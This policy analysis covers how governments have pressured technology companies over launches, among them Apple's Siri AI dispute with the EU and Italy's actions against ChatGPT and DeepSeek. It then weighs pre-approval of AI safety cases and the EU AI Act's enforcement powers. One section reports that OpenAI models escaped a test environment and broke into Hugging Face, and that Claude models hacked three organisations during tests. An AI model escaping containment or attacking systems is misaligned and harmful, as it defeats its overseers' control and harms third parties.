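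In June 2024 Apple said it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its new AI features for writing, images and notifications, to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. It said the Digital Markets Act could force it to weaken privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that Apple had in effect admitted the features would shut out competitors.

Americans received the first Apple Intelligence features in October 2024. Europeans could use them on Macs but had to wait about five months longer to use them on iPhones and iPads, until Apple released iOS 18.4 in spring 2025. In *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, Stan (2026) treats this delay as the first of two in the same conflict.

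Apple gave way in that it launched while the DMA remained in force and unchanged. Neither side announced a concession, so it is less clear what Apple had been waiting for. The same update added French, German, Italian and Spanish to Apple Intelligence, which had started in American English. Many Europeans would have had little use for the features before then, so Apple probably lost few sales by waiting.

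Apple launched live translation through its AirPods headphones in September 2025 but left out EU users. It brought the feature to the EU about three months later, in December, and said it had needed the time for extra engineering work to comply with the DMA.

### Siri AI

The second round began on 8 June 2026, when Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that EU users would not get it on iPhones or iPads and that there was no timetable. They would not get it on the Apple Watch either, because the watch version needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI, but they would get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

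Apple cited privacy and security. It objected to what it called an "extreme interpretation" of the DMA, under which any company's assistant could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. Apple warned that attackers can hijack such assistants to steal passwords and photos or change account settings. It had proposed software called the Trusted System Agent, which would sit between a rival's assistant and the phone. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU before introducing the agent over the following 18 months, but the Commission refused.

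Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disputed this account the next day, saying that nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from launching Siri AI and that the decision was Apple's alone, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a way to comply, and compared the Commission to a police officer who cannot excuse one driver from the speed limit. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* also quotes him as saying that Apple had been unable to develop a way of opening its system that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

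The two accounts agree that Apple wanted its own assistant on European iPhones for up to 18 months before rivals had full access, and that the Commission would not allow it. They disagree about whether this was a cautious way to comply or a request to ignore the law. A Commission official quoted in MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026) argued that a head start would have entrenched Siri for at least two years. The official also said Apple had described the Trusted System Agent only as a general concept, without details of how it would work, while Apple says it designed a solution. It is hard to judge who is right without seeing the proposal, but Apple's request for 18 months suggests that the software was some way from complete.

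EU customers can use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone, which helps to show what caused the delay. The DMA explains the difference because Apple is not a gatekeeper for Macs, even if the law left Apple free to launch on both devices. The GDPR and the AI Act do not explain it, because they apply whichever device a customer buys. Nor do missing languages, which would have affected Macs as well.

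### What has happened since June 2026

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, held a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, on 30 June. Both sides called the talks constructive. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, noted that neither side said what they had agreed and suspected they had agreed on very little. By then EU officials had received hundreds of emails from consumers who blamed Brussels for keeping the new Siri from them.

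Apple released iOS 27 in September without Siri AI for EU iPhones. In October, Bloomberg's Apple reporter Mark Gurman estimated that the delay would last about five months at best. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports that Gurman thinks Apple may be holding Siri AI back partly so that annoyed customers will pressure the Commission. Apple has not confirmed this. The emails show that the tactic could work, but not that Apple planned it.

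Later that month, MobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) relayed a podcast host's report from an Apple event that the outlook was better than the company's official wording implied. The article speculates that Siri AI will reach EU iPhones in spring 2027, and says Apple could have launched earlier by leaving out some functions, as Google does with its Gemini assistant. It also suggests that Apple may have blamed the EU because Siri AI was unfinished. This has some support, since Apple had already agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American lawsuit over the late arrival of its improved Siri, a delay unrelated to the EU. But an unfinished product would not explain why Mac users in the EU have Siri AI.

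On 8 December 2026 Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU. John Ternus, who succeeded Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive in September, said in Berlin that Apple wanted to make it available to everyone while protecting privacy and security. According to trend's *KI-Siri* (2026), Apple's proposal would let rival AI models answer users' requests without keeping the users' data. In the summer Apple said the offer was still open, although the European Commission had not taken it up.

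The cost of the dispute to Apple has grown, and it will affect more sales the longer it lasts. Siri AI was free when it launched, so Apple lost no direct revenue by withholding it, and it could still sell iPhones with the old Siri. But the dispute has also led Apple to withhold its new smart-home display, the Homeview, from the EU, and in November Apple began testing paid upgrades for people who use Siri AI heavily.

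European software companies have partly adapted. Apple said in June that developers in the EU would be unable to test the new Siri features for iPhone apps. But Ternus said in December that European developers were building support for Siri AI into their apps because so many of their customers live outside the EU. These companies may therefore offer customers abroad features that people in the EU can't use.

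Neither side has publicly given way, and the DMA has not changed. A Commission official quoted by MacRumors contrasted Apple with Google. Google's changes to Android led the Commission to open a formal consultation on how Google could comply and avoid heavy fines. If Google reaches an agreement first, Apple will find it harder to argue that compliance is impossible, although the two companies' systems differ.

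### How far privacy and competition disputes apply to safety

None of these disputes delayed an American launch. Google, Anthropic, Meta and Apple all released their products first in the United States and brought them to the EU later, in a restricted form, or not at all. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a staggered launch was always more profitable than delaying the launch everywhere.

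The companies also reduced what a delay cost them. Anthropic sold access to software developers, Meta offered a text-only model and Apple sold phones without the new assistant. A developer waiting for a safety approval could similarly keep selling its previous model. In the earlier example, a three-month wait in a market with 20% of profit cost $1.2 billion. If customers stayed with the older model and it earned half as much, the wait would cost $0.6 billion. But the developer would also lose less by never releasing the new model there. The most it would pay to comply would fall from $1.2 billion to $0.6 billion, so a government could not demand as much.

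Developers might accept a safety review more readily than Apple has accepted the DMA, particularly if the review is quick and has clear criteria. A safety case mainly requires tests, documents and time, none of which would give competitors an advantage. The DMA, by contrast, requires Apple, for as long as it sells iPhones, to share functions that help it sell them, and the GDPR put at risk Meta's access to a large supply of training data.

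But a regulator that finds a model too dangerous in a safety review may keep it off the market permanently or demand changes to its training. Either would cost the developer far more than providing an objection form. AI models are the main thing OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so a complete withdrawal would hurt them more, and is therefore less likely, than it would be for Apple.

A safety regulator would probably also receive proposals like Apple's to launch first and finish the work later. The Commission rejected Apple's proposal because Siri might have become too well established for rivals to catch up. A safety regulator would have a further reason to refuse if it feared that the model could help someone build a weapon, because a later fix could not undo an attack. If the regulator accepted, its power to approve models before release would become more like a power to recall them.

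Uncertainty caused some of the delays in Europe. Google and Meta did not know what data protection authorities would accept, and they faced large fines if they guessed wrong. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which would be more than $40 billion for Apple, based on its 2025 revenue. A company facing fines that large may wait for informal reassurance even when the law lets it launch. Formal approval before launch could reduce this uncertainty, but it would be less useful if regulators could still fine the developer afterwards over the same risk.

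Pre-approval would also shift blame for delays toward officials. Regnier could say that the delay to Siri AI was Apple's choice because Apple was legally free to launch. Officials who had not yet approved a safety case could not say that, and would have to defend the delay to voters who could see the model in use in other countries. The developer would also have good reason to direct its customers' complaints to those officials.

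## Standoffs in which single countries won, lost or compromised

The EU can offer companies access to about 450 million people. Italy, South Korea, Brazil, Australia and Canada each have less to bargain with, but all five have confronted foreign technology companies since 2021, and most got at least part of what they wanted. Of the nine disputes below, four concern AI and five concern news and social media, where companies have more often carried out a threat to leave.

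This section covers only nine cases, involving five companies. They were chosen for their prominence, so they leave out companies that quietly complied or quietly never launched. The cases may help identify what matters in such a dispute, but they cannot be used to estimate how often countries win.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Ten days earlier a fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also doubted that OpenAI had a legal ground for training on personal data, and objected that the company did not check users' ages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023). The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI then blocked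 Italian users itself.

On 12 April, the Garante's press notice *ChatGPT* set out the terms for the service's return to Italy. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice, ask Italian users to declare that they were adults, and let people object to the use of their data or have false statements about them corrected or erased. It had to rely on consent or legitimate interests, rather than its contract with users, as the legal ground for training on their data. The Garante gave it until 15 May to start a publicity campaign in the Italian media and until 31 May to submit a plan for proper age checks.

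ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the main deadline (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023). OpenAI had accepted nearly everything the Garante wanted at once. The Garante let the service back before the age checks existed and without deciding whether the training had been lawful. Its terms did not require OpenAI to retrain the model.

OpenAI applied some of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante said that some of the new information also reached users outside Europe (ANSA, 2023). OpenAI had reason to expect similar demands elsewhere. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists investigations that spring in Spain, Poland, France and several German states.

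Italy had less success in punishing OpenAI. In November 2024 the Garante fined it €15 million, partly for failing to carry out the publicity campaign. A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority in the EU could act against it. That changed in February 2024, when the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary and became the lead authority for the whole EU. The court held that Italy should have handed over the case.

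### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, released its chatbot app worldwide in January 2025. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, sent it questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU data protection law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the website still worked that day for people who already had accounts.

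The order was still in force in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum described DeepSeek as effectively excluded from Italy, which is hard to reconcile with the records of AGCM, Italy's consumer protection authority. AGCM (2025) noted that the chat page had been accessible from Italy since November 2023. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the ban, its staff recorded DeepSeek replying to an Italian greeting.

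In April 2025, AGCM, Italy's competition authority, opened a case over DeepSeek's weak warnings about "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots sometimes produce. DeepSeek cooperated, attending a hearing and promising permanent warnings in Italian, an Italian translation of its terms for visitors with Italian internet addresses, and work to reduce hallucinations. AGCM called the translated terms the first country-specific version of the site. It closed the case without finding an infringement, and the warnings were in place by April 2026, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026).

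South Korea's privacy regulator had more success with DeepSeek than the Garante did. The company suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025, after the regulator recommended a pause. The Korea Times' *China's AI model downloads temporarily blocked in South Korea over privacy concerns* (2025) reported that the company acted voluntarily after admitting that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

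DeepSeek then made the changes one at a time, on dates reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). From 17 March, users could refuse to have their data used for training. On 28 March, DeepSeek submitted a revised privacy policy, and on 10 April it stopped sending what users typed to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after the pause began. The regulator had not yet verified that the affiliate had deleted the text it already held, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

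DeepSeek may have treated the two countries differently because of their markets. It told the Korean regulator that it considered South Korea important, and The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns* (2025) reported about 1.2 million users there in late January. The legal consequences also differed, because accepting the Garante's view that EU law applied to DeepSeek would have made this hard to deny to other EU regulators, while a concession to South Korea applied only there. The Garante also moved from its first question to a ban in two days, while the Korean regulator spent weeks talking to a local representative DeepSeek had appointed for that purpose.

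Neither country's action removed the models themselves from circulation. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out that Italians could still download the weights from sites such as Hugging Face. The head of the Korean regulator, Ko Hak-su, did not try to stop Korean companies from building on such models. In March 2025 he said the use of open-source AI should be encouraged, Asia Business Daily (2025) reported.

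### Meta's training data in Brazil

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, a few weeks after Meta had paused similar plans in Europe. The authority set a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. Meta asked the authority to reconsider, but it refused.

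Meta also switched off AI tools that Brazilians were already using, including one that made stickers for WhatsApp. The company said the tools would be off while it discussed the authority's doubts. NDTV reported that Brazil is WhatsApp's second-largest market.

The authority lifted the order on 30 August after approving a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify Facebook and Instagram users, explain the training more clearly and tell people about their right to object, according to Digital Policy Alert. Meta could then train on Brazilians' posts, and Brazilians were better able to refuse. The fine can't have had much to do with this, because Meta would have owed only about R$3 million, or roughly half a million dollars, if it had ignored the order for all 59 days. In December the authority also barred X from training AI on children's data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Bans X from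 Using Children to Power Its AI* (2024).

### News payments in Australia and Canada

Australia proposed a law in 2020 to make Google and Facebook pay news publishers. If a platform and a publisher could not agree on a price, an arbitrator would choose between their final offers. In January 2021 Google told a Senate committee that it would withdraw its search engine from Australia if the law passed unchanged. Microsoft said its search engine, Bing, would stay and follow the rules. By mid-February Google was signing deals with Australia's largest publishers.

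Facebook blocked news in Australia on 18 February. It also blocked the pages of health departments, charities and emergency services, which it called a mistake. Five days later Facebook and the government reached an agreement, and news began to return on 26 February. Parliament passed the law with amendments that gave platforms a month's notice before it applied to them and required the government to consider any deals they had already made. Facebook then signed deals to pay several publishers, and the government did not apply the law to it, so it avoided arbitration. But in March 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it would not renew the deals, and that December the government announced a new charge on platforms that refused to pay publishers.

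Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram for Canadians on 1 August and kept the block in place during that month's wildfires, despite the prime minister's criticism. Reuters reported at the end of August that Canadians' use of Facebook had barely changed. The block was still in force in late 2025.

Google had also threatened to remove Canadian news from its search results. In November 2023, three weeks before the law took effect, it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, through a single organisation representing publishers. This was 58% of the C$172 million officials had estimated it would owe. They had estimated that Meta would owe C$62 million, which Meta refused to pay.

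### X in Brazil

In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused. On 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazilian law required X to have a legal representative, and when it did not appoint a replacement, Moraes suspended the service on 30 August.

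Moraes told internet providers to block X and set a fine of R$50,000 a day for people who reached it through a virtual private network. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Elon Musk, X's owner, controls through SpaceX. X gave way in September. It blocked the user accounts, named a representative and paid R$28.6 million in fines, and Moraes restored access on 8 October.

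### What separates the outcomes

| Dispute | Government's demand | Company's response | Duration | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and Google, 2021 | Pay news publishers | Threatened to withdraw search, then signed deals | About four weeks | Mostly Google |
| Australia and Facebook, 2021 | Pay news publishers | Blocked news, then signed deals | 8 days | Both |
| Italy and OpenAI, 2023 | Privacy notice, right to object, age checks | Blocked Italian users, then made changes | 4 weeks | Mostly OpenAI |
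| Canada and Meta, from 2023 | Pay news publishers | Removed news | More than two years | Neither |
| Canada and Google, 2023 | Pay news publishers | Threatened to remove news, then agreed to pay | 5 months | Both |
| Brazil and Meta, 2024 | Stop training AI on users' posts | Suspended AI tools, then offered notices and a right to object | 59 days | Both |
| Brazil and X, 2024 | Block accounts, name a representative | Closed its office, then complied | 39 days | X |
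| Italy and DeepSeek, from 2025 | Stop processing Italians' data | Removed its app but left the website open | More than a year | Neither |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Consent, right to object, Korean privacy policy | Paused downloads, then made most changes | 72 days | Mostly DeepSeek |

These outcomes depended more on how burdensome the demand was, compared with what the company would lose by refusing, than on anything else. OpenAI could satisfy Italy by adding web forms and rewriting a notice. In Canada, Meta faced yearly payments for news, which it said made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and it could remove the news and keep selling advertisements. Google probably paid when Meta didn't because a search engine that cannot find the news is much worse at its main job.

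Market size explains less. Canada has about 50% more people than Australia, yet it got nothing from Meta, while Australia got three years of payments. Australia had amended its bill to suit Facebook before passing it, and by 2023 Meta also cared less about news. Brazil, with more than 200 million people, got most of what it wanted from X, but from Meta it settled for notices and a right to object.

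A government can hold out longer against a company when people have a good substitute for its product. Microsoft's offer weakened Google's threat to leave Australia, and Brazilians joined Bluesky and Threads in large numbers while X was unavailable. Italians had few alternatives to ChatGPT in April 2023 because Google's chatbot was not yet available in the EU. Italy still prevailed, perhaps because complying was so easy for OpenAI that it had no reason to test how long Italians would tolerate the block.

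Local staff and assets help a government but are not essential. OpenAI had no office in Italy and complied within weeks. DeepSeek, which according to AGCM has no premises outside China, ignored one Italian authority and made commitments to another. X closed its office to protect its staff from the court, but Moraes could still freeze Starlink's accounts and order Brazilian internet providers to block the site. Italy's order was addressed only to DeepSeek's two companies in China, so the website stayed up when they didn't cooperate.

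A company that expects other countries to copy a demand may be more likely to comply or more likely to withdraw. OpenAI could reuse its Italian privacy notice in Spain or Poland, so the prospect of similar demands there made the work more worthwhile. By contrast, a law requiring payments to publishers creates a new expense in every country that copies it. Canada had modelled its law on Australia's, and California was considering one of its own when Meta decided to drop news in Canada. Meta therefore had good reason to show other legislatures that it would rather drop news than pay.

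### How an approved safety case compares

A safety case costs far more to write than a privacy notice, but a developer can reuse either in other countries. Waiting for approval is more like paying for news, because each country that adopts the rule adds to the developer's losses. A developer might therefore withhold its model from the first country to require approval, as Meta blocked news in Canada rather than pay publishers.

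These governments were also bargaining over products that people already used, except in Brazil, where the order to Meta concerned training. OpenAI and X lost existing users and could win them back by complying, whereas a model awaiting approval has no users yet. South Korea came closest to requiring approval. Ko said both sides had to agree that preparations were sufficient before DeepSeek's downloads could resume, so in practice the regulator could veto the relaunch. DeepSeek accepted this for ten weeks, but its website stayed open and its existing users were unaffected, so it gave up much less than a developer would by keeping a model out of the country entirely.

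None of the five governments made a company prove that a model was safe. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, came closest when it accepted DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations through better filtering of training data and further training. DeepSeek proposed these measures itself, and AGCM's decision doesn't specify how far errors must fall, so it lacks the pass-or-fail standard that a safety regulator would need.

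Enforcement could also make developers less candid. Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute of Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro told Fortune (2024) that Brazil had punished Meta for being the only large technology company to announce its training plans clearly and in advance. He expected other companies to disclose less as a result. A safety case depends on the developer describing its model's dangers frankly, and a developer that has seen a rival lose a market after being frank may leave out any dangers the regulator could not discover for itself.

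## What the EU can compel, and what lies beyond its reach

Of the market states, the EU is in the strongest position to require approval before release. It has many wealthy customers, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce a law written partly for frontier models. If the EU cannot make a foreign developer wait for approval, a smaller market acting alone is unlikely to be able to.

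The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026), Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them against attack, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models and the hardware they run on, and report serious incidents promptly.

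### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission would normally start by asking for documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over the records the Act obliges developers to keep, and any other information needed to judge whether the developer complies. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

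Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August, the Commission may request access to the model's weights and the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logging so the company cannot watch the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to any of this.

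If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the developer to meet particular duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate, although a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a harsh step. The AI Office can negotiate first, and if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

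Article 93 uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores such a request can face a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that breaks the Act's other rules, gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

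Because the limit depends on the previous year's turnover, it lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so the most the Commission could fine it in 2026 is about $138 million, little more than its average daily revenue in the second quarter of that year. A fine in 2027 could be several times larger. Google's limit would be about $12 billion if the Commission counted the revenue of its whole parent group, which was more than $400 billion in 2025.

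Withdrawal from the European market is a more serious threat than a fine for a company like Anthropic. If 10% of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, eleven days off that market would cost it as much in lost sales as this year's maximum fine.

### A veto without an approval rule

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It can then order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This requires only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

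Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model in June. In May the AI Office tells the company that its tests for biological risks look inadequate, and that the Commission will order the model off the market on launch day unless OpenAI repeats them. OpenAI could launch anyway and go to court, but it might then have to cut off customers it had just signed up, so it would probably repeat the tests. It would then be holding the launch until an official was satisfied, even though no law required approval. Google postponed Bard in 2023 in much the same way, after the Irish data protection regulator objected.

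The AI Office should often know about a model early enough to make such a threat. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can be well before release. Companies that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act, also write a report on each model's risks before releasing the model in the EU. The report resembles a safety case, but the developer does not have to wait for anyone to accept it.

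Like a recall power, this informal veto works only if officials act in time. The Commission also has to point to a probable infringement, whereas under an approval requirement the developer would have to show that its model is acceptably safe.

The legal basis for an interim order is also open to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention such orders. They authorise the Commission to write detailed procedural rules, and a developer could argue that the Commission used those rules to give itself a power the EU's legislators had not granted. The developer could also argue that it had broken no rule before its model was on the market. Until a court settles these questions, a developer with good lawyers may decide to defy an interim order.

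### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had reason to use its powers almost as soon as it got them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Days later Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext.

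In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, described this as its first regulatory move under the Act. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

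By mid-October the AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the break-ins. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 9 October the Commission convened the Scientific Panel for a special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI systems.

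Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported the same position on 6 December.

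Four months after enforcement began, the Commission was still at the first step, requesting information under Article 91. It can evaluate a model or ask for its withdrawal without opening formal proceedings, though opening them would bring it closer to a fine. If it finds the companies' answers inadequate, it can move straight to an evaluation under Article 92.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament asks the Commission to go further and use every step of enforcement, up to removing models from the market. The group also points out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. It treats attacks on European systems as established, whereas the Commission is still asking the companies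 where the EU was affected.

Staffing may explain some of the slowness. In the months before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request in August, even if none of them worked on evaluations. If proceedings open in January, about six months will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure, as long as the entire commercial life of the model in the earlier example.

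### The dispute over the research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence, because both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8), as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, extends this to research aimed at a product. Some lawyers told Euronews that the exemption puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

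Whether the exemption in Article 2(8) applies may depend on which models escaped. If a developer was testing a model it already sold in Europe, the exemption would not obviously apply, since the testing did not come before release. It fits an unreleased model much better.

The Commission has other arguments. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, and Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The companies would reply that they meant to run their tests in closed environments, and that an accidental escape does not turn these into real-world tests. They would also point out that duties under Article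 55 fall on companies that supply models in the EU, so "development" may refer only to the development of models later released there.

If the companies win, the Commission will have little control over what happens inside a laboratory before a launch. The EU could still require approval before a model is released, because an approval rule sets a condition for entering the market. Officials can demand test records as evidence without having any power over how the developer ran the test.

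### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The first recipients included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. The EU had no access to an early version, but Britain's AI Security Institute tested one and found that it completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS.

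The Commission wanted EU institutions, especially the cybersecurity agency ENISA, to be able to examine the model. ENISA could use it to look for weaknesses in European systems. Early in May, Anthropic declined to meet ENISA and members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli confirmed that the office's own talks with Anthropic had not secured access.

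George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission that month offering access to a new OpenAI model with skills similar to those of Mythos. According to KFGO, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, but that it was too early to speculate about access from Anthropic. OpenAI's offer helped ENISA prepare for this kind of model in general, but officials could not learn what Mythos itself could do by testing OpenAI's model.

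Regnier also pointed to the powers the Commission would soon have, saying that after August it would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said access would become mandatory where necessary, Agence Europe reported.

In June, Anthropic promised ENISA access to Mythos, but the agency waited another three months to get it. During that time, the US government ordered Anthropic to take Mythos offline temporarily. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the negotiations had taken five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that by then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the EU still could not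 access.

It is hard to say how much the threat of compulsion helped. Anthropic made its promise before the Commission's powers took effect and kept it afterwards, as a company trying to avoid a formal order might. But the American intervention could explain much of the delay, and Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful about who could use the model. Accounts of the dispute describe a negotiation and mention no order under Article 92.

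An order might have failed anyway. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that the AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Commission could argue that Mythos was on the market if Anthropic supplied it commercially to even a few European companies, but its claim would have been much weaker if every recipient was American. This gap is serious because developers are most likely to restrict the release of their most dangerous models, and withholding such a model from European customers may also put it beyond European regulators' authority.

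The dispute also shows how much a company controls when a regulator depends on its consent. Anthropic decided when ENISA could begin testing and which version it could use, so the agency was testing one version while the company was supplying the next to others. CEPS described the EU as queuing for a view of a threat to its own infrastructure. Under pre-approval, a developer that wanted to sell a model in Europe would have to bring it to the regulator first. This would have made little difference for Mythos, which Anthropic had no plans to offer to the European public in that form.

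### American trade pressure

A country that restricts an American developer in its market may also face retaliation from the American government. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump threatened tariffs and other measures against countries that tax, fine or regulate American technology companies in ways his administration considers unfair. A White House fact sheet named the DMA and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content.

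Canada gave in a few months later. It had adopted a 3% tax on the revenue that large digital companies earn from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks and promised new tariffs within a week. Canada announced on 29 June that it would drop the tax, and the talks resumed. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, so the tariffs could have cost it far more than the tax would have raised. But Canada has kept its law on payments for news.

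Britain, by contrast, kept its 2% digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. American pressure does not always work, even on a country with a much smaller market than the EU.

The United States has put pressure on the EU over its digital rules. On 25 August 2025 Trump said that countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory could face higher tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. That December, after the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the US trade representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in return, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States.

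US trade retaliation became slower in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs. His administration turned to other laws, including Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation first. The trade representative said new investigations were likely to cover digital services taxes and discrimination against American technology companies.

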